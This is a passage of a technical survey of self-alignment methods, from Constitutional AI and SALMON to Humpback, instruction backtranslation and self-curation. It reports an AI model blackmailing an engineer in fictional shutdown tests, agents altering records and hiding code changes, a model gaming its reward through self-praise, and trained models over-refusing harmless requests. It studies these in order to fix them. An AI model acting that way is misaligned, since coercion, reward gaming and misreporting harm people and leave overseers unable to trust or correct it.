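The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well. Using more principles did not make the revisions significantly more harmless, though Bai and colleagues expected it to make them more varied. The model had probably already learned what a harmless answer looks like, well enough that almost any reasonable principle could prompt one.

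In the second stage, a model takes over the labeling. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provoking prompt. A base model then sees the conversation, a principle from another set of 16, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." If the base model gives the options probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$, the label is $p = P_A/(P_A+P_B)$, and the usual loss for training a reward model on such a label is

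$$-\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. This is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = p$, so a label of 0.7 calls for a lead of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. A label of 1 would push the lead up without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels than with labels of 0 and 1.

Constitutional AI also tried having the helpful RLHF model reason step by step before choosing between two responses. The resulting probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped. This limits one response's lead in score over the other to about 0.41 points.

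The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But with too much training, it became harsh with users or added stock reassurances to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

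Constitutional AI fine-tunes a base model, and in the simpler version a base model also supplies the harmlessness labels. But a model trained on human feedback writes all the answers in the first stage, and human choices define what counts as helpful. The experiment is good evidence that written principles can replace human labels for harm, but it doesn't show that a base model can become an assistant this way, which Dromedary set out to test.

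### One preference label in SALMON

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started from the base model Llama 2 70B. They first applied the shortened version of Self-Align, with six examples and a seventeenth principle about replying in the user's language. Instead of generating prompts, they took about 150,000 from existing collections, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT, and had Llama 2 write the answers.

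The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses to 9,800 prompts and compared each pair separately under each of ten principles, including some on honesty and helpfulness. These principles were meant to replace the human comparisons that Constitutional AI needed for helpfulness.

Language models often favor whichever option comes first, so the program asks each question twice, with the order reversed the second time. Let $d_1$ be the log-probability of choosing the first response minus that of choosing the second, and $d_2$ the same difference after the swap. The score is

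$$s = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

If the model favors the option labeled A by a fixed amount $b$, regardless of that option's content, then $d_1 = s + b$ and $d_2 = s - b$, and averaging the two cancels the bias.

To make a training example, the program draws several of the principles at random and turns some into their opposites. The principle with the largest gap between the two responses decides the label. Sun and colleagues give an example with three principles, of which the ethical one is reversed:

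| Principle | Response A | Response B | A's lead | A's lead under the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (reversed) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The largest gap is the 2 points for ethics. Because the guideline now calls for the opposite of ethical content, those points count for response A, which is labeled the better one. Without the reversal, B would have been labeled better. The reward model is therefore trained on similar pairs with opposite labels, and it can only predict the labels by using the guideline, which is part of its input. Letting one principle decide is crude, because a response that wins by 2 points on one principle is labeled better even if it loses by 1.9 on each of the others.

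In Constitutional AI, the principles affect only the labels, and the reward model takes only the conversation as input, so changing a principle means relabeling the data and retraining. With SALMON, one can edit the principles and keep the same reward model. Sun and colleagues illustrate this by having the model write 64 answers to a request for a hacking forum on the dark web, then using the reward model to pick the best answer under different principles. It picked a brief refusal when given principles about harmlessness. When the principles were about helpfulness, it picked an answer that also declined but explained the risks and named places to learn about security legally.

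The model that made the labels was a fairly weak judge. When it was asked directly which of two responses was better, its choice matched people's 68.4% of the time on helpfulness and 54.3% on harmlessness, where guessing would give 50%. The finished reward model reached 72.1% and 71.2%, but it had trained on existing human preference data before being trained on the labeling model's labels.

### Rewards that the model learned to exploit

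The last stage is PPO. For each prompt, the program draws three principles from a new list of 14 and puts them into the reward model's guideline. It draws the principle on consistent reasoning more often for reasoning problems and the principle on ethics more often for provoking prompts.

In early runs, Dromedary-2 learned three habits that raised its score without improving its answers: it gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own response at the end, and taught too much, for example by adding similar problems after solving the one in question. Developers using RLHF usually deal with such habits by collecting new human comparisons of the latest model's answers, as Meta did weekly for Llama 2. Sun and colleagues instead added a rule against each habit to the guideline. The rule against self-praise requires the AI to "avoid commenting its own response."

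They tested this rule against self-praise separately. They took responses from a human preference dataset, presumably the worse one in each pair, and added a few sentences declaring the response helpful, accurate, safe and very detailed. With ordinary helpfulness principles, the reward model picked the better response only 17.3% of the time. With the rule, it did so 89.8% of the time, and its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%.

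An earlier version of the reward model, trained only on existing preference datasets, scored 56.3% on the altered pairs, so the model-generated labels seem to have made the problem much worse. The model that produced those labels scored only 20% when asked directly. It apparently accepted a response's description of itself as true, and the reward model learned to do the same. A written rule fixed this, but the researchers had to read outputs to find each such habit.

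They also added two rewards that involve no principles at all. One is a bonus for answering in the language of the prompt, because weaker assistants sometimes reply in English to other languages. The other depends on length:

$$\text{bonus} = c \cdot \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{1024}$$

with $c = 5$ for general questions and $c = -2$ for reasoning problems. Sun and colleagues explain that their self-trained judge sometimes struggled to identify the more helpful response, and that users and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer ones. The bonus is large. If the program simply adds it to the reward model's score, 500 extra tokens are worth 2.4 points, as much as a response that the reward model expects to win 92% of the time. At least some of Dromedary-2's taste for detail therefore came from a number that the researchers set by hand.

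### How helpful Dromedary-2 was

GPT-4 judged the results, and Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. Meta trained its assistant, Llama 2 Chat, from the same base model on more than a million human preferences.

| Model (70 billion parameters) | MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn | AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before PPO | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 | – |
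| Dromedary-2 after PPO | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 | 92.7% |

Before any reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 scored about the same on MT-Bench as Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Training on answers that Llama 2 wrote with the principles and six examples in its prompt was enough to reach that level. Reinforcement learning with PPO then added 0.46 points, mostly on the follow-up questions. For comparison, ChatGPT scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 9.00.

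AlpacaEval ranks the two assistants in the opposite order, so the claim that Dromedary-2 "significantly" surpasses Llama 2 Chat depends on the choice of benchmark. GPT-4 also tends to rate long answers higher, which makes it hard to say how much of the 0.46 points is due to the length bonus. Training Llama 2 Chat itself with SALMON, using only principles about helpfulness, raised its score from 6.88 to just 6.95.

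Tests with checkable answers are less exposed to this problem. Dromedary-2 solved 40.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 35.0% for Llama 2 Chat. On questions in various languages, it scored 64.3, about the same as the base model's 63.5, while Llama 2 Chat had dropped to 27.9. Dromedary-2's truthfulness score also rose during PPO.

Some hand-picked examples show how PPO changed the model's answers. Asked to speak as Elon Musk about going to Mars, the model first said that it couldn't fully imitate a real person, and after PPO it played the part. In a problem about remainders, it first concluded that dividing by 4 can leave a remainder of 8, and after PPO it gave the correct answer, 0. But when asked how superposition relates to quantum entanglement, the model after PPO added an unrequested section on computing and cryptography, followed by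 a summary. In that case, the length bonus evidently outweighed the rule against teaching too much.

Sun and colleagues established that a model built from a base model can improve through reinforcement learning without new human comparisons of its own answers. They call their result a "definitive confirmation" that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback for a base model, but that is too strong because the reward model had already been trained on human preferences.

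### Teaching an assistant a written policy

Later work has mostly started from finished assistants and used principles to make them safer. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a developer has a new safety policy but no examples of compliant answers. Given the policy, a strong outside model, such as GPT-5.4, generates requests that would violate it.

The assistant then learns the policy from these requests by context distillation, with two changes. The student writes the responses it trains on, and the loss compares the two distributions in the opposite direction:

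$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{T}}(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $C$ is the policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{\mathrm{T}}$ is the teacher, a copy of the same model that has the policy in its prompt. The direction matters for rare, dangerous continuations. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the student gives the dangerous one a probability of 0.2 while the teacher gives it 0.001. The loss in this direction is 0.88, compared with 0.22 in the usual direction, so the student has a much stronger reason to stop.

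Wu and colleagues also select the requests on which the policy makes the most difference. They measure how much more probable the student finds its own answer than the teacher's, per token, and keep the requests with the largest gap. With the same amount of training, this raised the share of attacks that the model resisted on one jailbreak test from 74% to 88%, compared with a random selection. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.)

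The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, one of the three instruction-tuned models tested. The figure for successful attacks is an average over four tests, and the harmless requests are ones that look dangerous.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
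| Fine-tuning on written safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

The trained model was much safer than the same assistant with the policy in its prompt, although it was trained only to match a teacher prompted in that way. Sun and colleagues reported a similarly surprising result when they trained the principles into the first Dromedary. In PolicyAlign, a plausible explanation is that the teacher also improves during training, because its weights are a running average of the student's.

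In Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment (SGASA), the model writes the policy too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, used Qwen3 reasoning models, which are already assistants, and gave them a small set of requests that people had labeled harmful or harmless. The method has four steps:

1. The model expands the set with Self-Instruct and keeps new requests only if repeated checks of its own mostly agree on the label.
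2. It writes a guideline for telling the two kinds apart.
3. It applies the guideline to other requests, then revises it in light of the harmful ones it answered and the harmless ones it refused. It does this four times.
4. It keeps whichever of the five versions scores best on a separate set.

With its own guideline in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model responded safely to 93% of harmful requests disguised as educational ones, up from 7%, and still answered every harmless one. On a second dataset, the model's score, which averages safety on harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones, rose from 72.6% to 96.0%. A prompt based on OpenAI's published usage policies gave 89.6%. Training with Self-Align left the score at 72.6%, perhaps because none of its principles is about disguised requests.

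The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with its own guideline (77.6%) than with OpenAI's policy (86.0%), but it reached 92.8% with the guideline from the 8-billion-parameter model. It was evidently better at following a good guideline than at writing one. Under its own guideline, a fictional setting was a reason to answer, while the larger model's guideline required it to refuse harmful requests even in fiction.

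After training to act on its guideline without seeing it, the 8-billion-parameter model kept part of the gain and scored 86.7%. The training also made it refuse 17% of the harmless requests in that dataset, instead of 3%. In one case, the model reasoned that a story was fine to write and then refused to write it. Attackers who could adapt their prompts to the trained models still succeeded on 28% to 58% of the behaviors they tried, even against the more resistant version in each test.

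### Documents and stories about a constitution

Training can also give the model a policy to read. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, Claude acted as an AI agent that learned from company emails that it would be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training, which was almost all ordinary chat, had not covered such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, which included much science fiction.

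They therefore started from a base model and continued its pretraining on text that other models had written. Some of this text was documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rest was stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chat transcripts. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

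This has little in common with bootstrapping apart from the starting point, because already trained models helped write the documents and the chat transcripts came from Anthropic's normal training data. But it suggests that principles can influence a base model before it has learned to act as an assistant. Documents also taught the content of the constitution better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

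Other experiments in the same study continued training Claude Sonnet 4, a finished assistant, and measured the average rate of misbehavior over three such tests:

- The rate was 22% at the start. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well only brought it down to 15%.
- When the AI in those scenarios also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data to about 1%.
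- A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, did equally well.

The advice data depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution, much like the revisions in Constitutional AI. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

Training on scenarios that resembled the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits, while training on the advice data improved both. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on principles and reasons carries over to new situations better than training on good behavior alone. They say their tests cover a limited set of failures.

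Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training fixed little beyond the test. The two accounts differ on how widely the better kinds of training generalize, and the evidence since May favors caution. In a follow-up to the blackmail research, Anthropic notes substantial progress on the original scenarios but also describes agents in other simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript.

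## Instruction backtranslation: Humpback and its successors

In most of the pipelines so far, a model wrote the answers for the training data, and when that model was a base model, the answers were the weakest part. Instruction backtranslation instead takes text that people wrote for other purposes, treats it as the response, and has a model write the instruction that the text would answer. As with backtranslation in machine translation, the model's mistakes are then mainly in the input, where they do less harm.

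### LongForm

Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *LongForm*, built an early dataset of this kind. They took 10,000 texts from C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and 5,000 from Wikipedia. To keep news stories from dominating, they sorted the C4 texts into groups by similarity and used one from each group. They then gave each text to text-davinci-003 and asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?"

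For one of the texts, in which a person praises pizza rolls dipped in ranch dressing, text-davinci-003 wrote the instruction "Describe your favorite snack food." The instruction fits the text, but an assistant trained on the pair would learn to claim that it eats pizza rolls.

Crowd workers judged 97 of 100 instructions relevant to their texts. Köksal and colleagues compare this with the 54% of Self-Instruct examples that were fully valid. But the workers judged only relevance, which is an easier test than whether the text is a good answer to the instruction.

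The full dataset also includes 12,739 examples from question-and-answer sites, how-to guides and existing research datasets. LLaMA 7B trained on it scored 19.7 on recipes, stories and long explanations, compared with 14.6 for Alpaca, which has the same base model. The score measures overlap with a human-written reference, so it favors a model that has learned to imitate web text.

A more informative test compared models trained on different parts of the dataset. Training on the research datasets alone gave a score of 13.6. Adding the question-and-answer and how-to examples, whose instructions mostly come from people, raised it to 18.6, while adding the backtranslated examples instead raised it to 19.9. Machine-written instructions therefore worked at least as well as human ones when people had written the responses. However, the machine-written instructions came from a model trained with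 RLHF, so that half of each backtranslated pair is distillation.

### How Humpback builds its data

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, did without the outside assistant. Their model, Humpback, is LLaMA trained on web text with instructions that LLaMA itself wrote:

1. The researchers took 3,200 pairs of an instruction and an answer from Open Assistant, the volunteer project. They used only the first exchange of each English conversation and only top-ranked answers.
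2. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs in reverse, so that it learned to write the instruction from the answer. This is the backward model.
3. They cut 502,133 segments out of ClueWeb, a collection of web pages. Each segment is the text under one heading, between 600 and 3,000 characters long.
4. The backward model wrote an instruction for each segment.
5. A second copy of LLaMA, trained on the 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, rated the results, and the researchers kept the 41,821 best.
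6. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA on these and the seed pairs together.

An ordinary assistant models $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ given an instruction $x$, whereas the backward model estimates $p(x \mid y)$. Training the backward model amounts to instruction tuning with instructions and responses swapped.

Li and colleagues base the method on two explicit assumptions, that some text on the web would be an excellent answer to some instruction and that a model can work out what that instruction is. Two of their examples show the assumptions holding and failing.

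The text in the good example describes diamond engagement rings of the Art Deco era, with short sections on the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts. The backward model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." A user could easily have asked this, and the text answers it in an organized way.

The poor example begins with promotional text from a company called Inclusive Sports Coaching, which describes its programs of 8 or 12 sessions and its reports for parents. The backward model generated a request from a user who owns this company and wants to know what to include in materials for parents. The text doesn't answer that request. It describes the company's services as "we", so a model trained on this pair would learn to answer a request for advice with an advertisement. Almost no request has this text as its ideal answer, so the first assumption failed,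 and that caused the second to fail too.

### Tags for the two sources

Seed answers sound like an assistant, but web text usually doesn't. Li and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each training example, much as translation researchers had tagged their synthetic data. They added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to seed pairs and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to web pairs.

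| Tags in training | Tags when tested | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59.96% |
| One per source | None | 62.70% |
| One per source | Assistant tag | 62.69% |
| One per source | Both tags together | 66.47% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. If the comparisons were independent, the 6.5-point difference between the first and last rows would be about 1.5 times its own standard error, so the tags probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

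Humpback did best with both tags at once, a combination absent from its training data, whereas users run the translation systems without the tag. A plausible explanation is that the model learned an assistant's style from one source and a wider range of content from the other, and using the two tags together elicits both. On a small set of sensitive prompts, using the assistant tag alone tended to produce safer answers.

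### How Humpback compared with other assistants

The win rates below are from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges each model's responses against those of text-davinci-003. Guanaco is LLaMA trained on Open Assistant conversations, and LIMA is LLaMA trained on 1,000 examples that researchers wrote or selected by hand.

| Base model | Assistant | Human-annotated examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B | Humpback | 3,200 | 79.84% |
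| LLaMA 33B | Open Assistant's RLHF model | 161,000 | 66.52% |
| LLaMA 33B | Guanaco | 9,000 | 65.96% |
| LLaMA 65B | Humpback | 3,200 | 83.71% |
| LLaMA 65B | Guanaco | 9,000 | 71.80% |
| LLaMA 65B | LIMA | 1,000 | 62.70% |
| Llama 2 70B | Humpback | 3,200 | 87.94% |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 Chat | 1.4 million | 92.66% |

Guanaco is the most useful comparison because its data has the same source as Humpback's seeds. It had nearly three times as many human examples but still did worse by 12 to 14 points, so the web text evidently made up for Humpback's smaller number of human examples. Some of Humpback's advantage may be due to longer answers. The selected web texts averaged 1,663 characters and the seed answers 1,072, and these win rates don't correct for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

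With Llama 2 70B, Humpback scored within 5 points of Meta's own assistant and about the same as Dromedary-2, which scored 88.3% from the same base model. Copying ChatGPT, as Vicuna does, still worked better at a given size. Vicuna 33B scored 88.99%, 9 points above Humpback 33B.

Human workers also compared the answers. For each prompt, they saw two answers in random order and chose the better one, or neither. They preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco, text-davinci-003 and Claude. Li and colleagues describe this result as roughly consistent with GPT-4's judgments, but GPT-4 had given Claude a higher win rate (88.39%) than Humpback 65B.

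The choice of workers could have affected the result. The researchers picked 29 of 1,000 applicants, partly by testing whether each one agreed with the researchers' unanimous choices on ten pairs of answers. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it also selects people who share the researchers' taste. The test pairs came from a different model, so the screening did not directly favor Humpback.

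### More data, and what it added

Li and colleagues also measured how quickly LLaMA 7B improves as its training set grows. They fitted

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $w$ is the win rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. A larger $\alpha$ means that additional data helps more. Humpback's data had the highest value, 6.95. Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4 had 5.40, Open Assistant 4.43 and the original Alpaca data 1.99. If the logarithm is natural, doubling Humpback's data adds 4.8 points and doubling Alpaca's adds 1.4.

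The coefficient describes how fast a dataset's results improve as it grows, so one with a low value could still give a better model at a given size. The line also can't continue forever, because a win rate can't exceed 100%. Still, neither the 7B nor the 65B model had stopped improving at 40,000 examples, whereas GPT-3 gained almost nothing from Self-Instruct data beyond about 16,000 instructions. More data seems to keep helping as long as the responses are good, but adding web pairs without selection didn't help at all.

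LLaMA trained only on the selected web pairs improved as their number grew but did not beat LLaMA trained only on seed pairs. Training on both worked much better than training on either alone. Li and colleagues explain that the seed answers are the kind of text an assistant should write, while the web pairs broaden the range of topics and tasks. This agrees with what the tags suggest, and it means that the 3,200 human pairs matter throughout the process. They are used to train the backward model and the model that rates its output, and the final model then learns from them how an assistant writes.

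On 41 of 251 test prompts, Humpback beat the reference and the seed-only model did not. Thirty of these were requests for information or advice and only three were reasoning problems, as one might expect from web text. The count leaves out any prompts on which Humpback did worse than the seed-only model.

In one of the paper's examples of improved mathematical reasoning, Humpback's answer is wrong. The problem is to find Jeff's average speed when he jogs two laps of a 3-mile course, the first in 20 minutes and the second in 25. The correct answer is 8 miles per hour. The seed-only model counted only one lap and answered 4. Humpback correctly got 6 miles in 45 minutes but then divided 6 by 0.45, as if 45 minutes were 0.45 hours, and answered 13.33. Its answer is better organized and gets one more step right, but its final figure is further from the correct speed than the seed-only model's.

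Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, also suggest that the training mostly brought out existing abilities. Humpback 65B answered 59.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.8% for LLaMA, but LLaMA reached 63.4% with five worked examples in its prompt.

Humpback also failed on requests that web pages rarely answer, such as drawing a cat with text characters or writing a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Backtranslation can only teach kinds of answers that people have already published.

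### Rewriting the web's answers

Humpback depended on good web text, which it took from ClueWeb. ClueWeb requires paid access and favors popular pages, and the researchers had to write rules for extracting clean segments. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) instead used Dolma, an open collection of web documents with the page structure already removed. They generated and selected instructions as in Humpback, then had Llama 2 70B Chat rewrite each document as an answer.

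In one case, the backward model wrote a question about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe. The web page begins with a note about browsing a blog's archive, followed by congratulations to a conductor on an award, before mentioning the tour. The rewritten answer starts with the tour's date and conductor. Humpback could only have trained on the page as it was or discarded it.

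The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 2 70B after training on different responses, with the same reference model as before.

| Training responses | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback's selected ClueWeb segments | 41,800 | 88.18% |
| Selected Dolma documents | 51,200 | 87.42% |
| Unselected Dolma documents, rewritten | 51,200 | 90.52% |
| Selected Dolma documents, rewritten | 51,200 | 91.74% |
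| Selected Dolma documents, rewritten | 25,600 | 90.22% |
| Llama 2 Chat's own answers to the same instructions | 25,600 | 87.58% |

Rewriting helped more than selection did. The last two rows show whether the web document still matters once an assistant rewrites it. The rewritten answers did 2.6 points better than the assistant's own, though this difference is less than two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the assistant's own answers were longer on average (567 tokens) than the rewritten ones (468).

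The rewritten texts nonetheless differed a lot from the originals. Nguyen and colleagues used MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, with 1 meaning alike. The assistant's own answers scored 0.03 against the web documents and 0.34 against the rewritten ones.

The rewriting prompt includes instructions to copy where possible and to try not to add facts, but the model didn't always follow them. In one example, the instruction is to write a press release about Apple buying Shazam, and the web text is a single sentence announcing the completed purchase. The rewritten version is a full press release with quotations from both companies' chief executives that don't appear in the source. Rewriting therefore loses part of the advantage of human-written outputs.

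It also brings in Meta's human feedback through Llama 2 Chat. Rewriting with the model trained only on the 3,200 seed pairs would have avoided this, but when Nguyen and colleagues tried it, the results were worse. The best student scored 91.74%, just below the 92.66% scored by Llama 2 Chat, which had edited the student's training data.

When Llama 2 Chat answered instructions from several datasets, student models trained on the backtranslated instructions did better than those trained on Alpaca's or Self-Instruct's. Students trained on real users' requests to ChatGPT did better still, even after the researchers limited those requests to a similar length.

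### Web reconstruction

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, gave the assistant a still larger part. Their method, WebR, uses each web document in one of two ways:

- For two thirds of the examples, the document becomes part of the instruction. An assistant invents a request to rework it, such as summarizing one part in a certain style, and then carries out the request.
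- For the rest, the assistant guesses an instruction that the document would answer, as in backtranslation. It answers the instruction without looking at the document and then revises its answer with the document in view.

In both cases the human text is now source material, and the assistant writes every response. With GPT-4o mini as the assistant, 100,000 examples cost an estimated $38.57.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with plain backtranslation, using the same web documents for both methods and Llama 3 70B Instruct for all generation. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100,000 examples from each method, and also on Magpie data, which uses no web text. AlpacaEval here compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, a much harder baseline than the one used to evaluate Humpback.

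| Training data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval prompts fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | 5.24% | 3.74 | 26.85% |
| Magpie | 23.62% | 6.26 | 33.83% |
| WebR | 25.33% | 6.95 | 41.40% |

The backtranslation that Jiang and colleagues tested did very badly, but it differed somewhat from Humpback's method. They list it as needing no human effort, so they apparently left out the seed pairs, which were essential in Humpback's experiments. Their documents were also ordinary web pages, mathematical texts and code, without ClueWeb's bias toward popular pages. The result is therefore good evidence that raw web text makes poor training responses, but weaker evidence about Humpback.

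Magpie's score suggests that most of WebR's lead over backtranslation comes from having an assistant write the responses. The web documents helped less with general appeal to a judge than with following precise instructions, where WebR was 7.6 points ahead of Magpie. Like Magpie, WebR depends on an assistant that people had already trained, although Jiang and colleagues call the method "fully automated".

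### Instruction pairs as pretraining data

Researchers have also applied these ideas to pretraining. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), Nguyen and several of the same colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct identify the purpose of each web document and write an improved version for use as pretraining data. *RePro* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to stay faithful to the original, which addresses the kind of fabrication seen in the Shazam example.

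Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and turned a whole pretraining corpus into instruction pairs:

1. They collected real requests from chat logs, search engines and forums, and had a small model turn about 18 million of them into templates with blanks for the specifics.
2. A second model matched each document with six templates that it could fill and answer.
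3. A third model filled in the blanks and picked out the passage that answers the question. At least 80% of each answer had to come from the document. To save computation, the model wrote only the first and last words of a passage, and a program copied everything in between.
4. A judge model removed weak pairs.

This produced more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers, both made up mostly of human-written text. But copying text from a source also copies its faults. For example, the pipeline matched a template asking about the effects of a medical condition with an email discussion about flossing. The resulting answer on the effects of diabetes covers only teeth and gums and includes the misspelling "xerosomia".

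Patel and colleagues then trained models from scratch on these pairs alone, so there was no base model in the usual sense. They compared these models with others trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. MixEval combines questions from many existing tests, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the answers of the model trained on pairs.

| Model size (parameters) | MixEval, original documents | MixEval, instruction pairs | Judge prefers instruction pairs |
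|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 18.5% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 24.0% | 33.0% | 63.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 42.6% | 59.0% |

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, accuracy on questions about a given passage rose from 13.6% to 38.0%, but accuracy on trivia questions rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%. In this run, the pairs seem to have improved the model's ability to use information more than its recall of facts. With a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, trivia accuracy rose more, from 3.2% to 13.2%.

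Some of the difference comes from practice at answering, because the models trained on documents had no instruction tuning before the test. Practice doesn't explain all of it, since the model trained on these pairs beat one pretrained on another set of machine-made questions and answers 76% of the time. Comparing the two kinds of model after giving both the same instruction tuning would be more informative.

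## Letting the model choose its own training data

Most of the pairs that Humpback's backward model produced were poor training examples, so the result depended on which ones the researchers kept. Li and colleagues left this choice to the model too, in a step they call self-curation, where the model scores candidate examples and keeps the best for its own training. The model was rather bad at selecting examples, but the web pairs improved results only with this step. Without it, they gave no gain at any dataset size, and LLaMA trained on uncurated pairs alone sometimes got worse as their number grew.

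### Humpback's curator

The curator, LLaMA fine-tuned on the seed pairs, reads an instruction and the web text that goes with it, writes a brief justification and gives a score:

| Score | What the rating prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Incomplete, vague or off-topic, or containing promotional text or someone's personal experience |
| 2 | Covers most of the request but doesn't answer it directly |
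| 3 | Complete and helpful, but written from another person's point of view, as in a blog post |
| 4 | A clear and complete answer in an assistant's voice, with small flaws |
| 5 | A perfect answer from an assistant |

The scale measures voice as well as quality. The sports coaching advertisement should get a 1, and an excellent blog post that answers the question in full should get no more than a 3. The scoring therefore favors web text that happens to read like an assistant's answer.

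The researchers ran the selection twice. The seed-tuned model rated all 502,133 candidates, and they trained a second model on the seed pairs and the best of the web pairs. This second model then rated all the candidates again. It gave 195,043 of them a score of at least 4 and 41,821 a score of at least 4.5. The final model trained on the smaller set, which is 8% of the candidates. LLaMA 7B learned more from these pairs than from the larger set.

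Instructions in the smaller set averaged 115 characters, compared with 352 in the whole pool. The coaching instruction is long because it repeats much of the page's text, and the curator may have removed many others like it.

### Why a poor selector still helps

To check the curator, one of the researchers labeled 250 pairs, rating 20% of them (about 50) as high quality and the other 200 as low quality. Precision is the share of selected pairs that are high quality, and recall is the share of high-quality pairs that are selected. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

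| Selector | Precision | Recall | Good pairs selected | Bad pairs selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA tuned on the seed pairs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 4 or 5 of 50 | 5 or 6 of 200 |
| The second model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 22 of 50 | 20 of 200 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 46 of 50 | 6 of 200 |

The first model missed nine good pairs in ten, and more than half of what it selected was bad. But choosing at random would have given 20% good pairs, so its selection was still about twice as good as the pool. If $\pi$ is the share of good pairs in the pool, $R$ the recall, $F$ the share of bad pairs that the selector lets through and $P$ the precision, then

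$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R}{F}$$

Any selector that accepts a larger share of the good pairs than of the bad ones will raise the proportion of good pairs in the training data. The pool has one good pair for every four bad ones. The first model accepted 9% of the good pairs and about 3% of the bad ones, which multiplied the ratio of good to bad by 3. The second model multiplied it by 4, and GPT-4 by 29.

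Low recall matters little here because web text is cheap. A team that starts with half a million web pages can discard 91% of the good answers, which would be too expensive if it had paid people to write them.

The results for the first model are uncertain because they are based on about ten selected pairs. Its true precision could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 70%, so it may have been little better than chance. Recall clearly improved in the second round, from 4 or 5 good pairs to 22.

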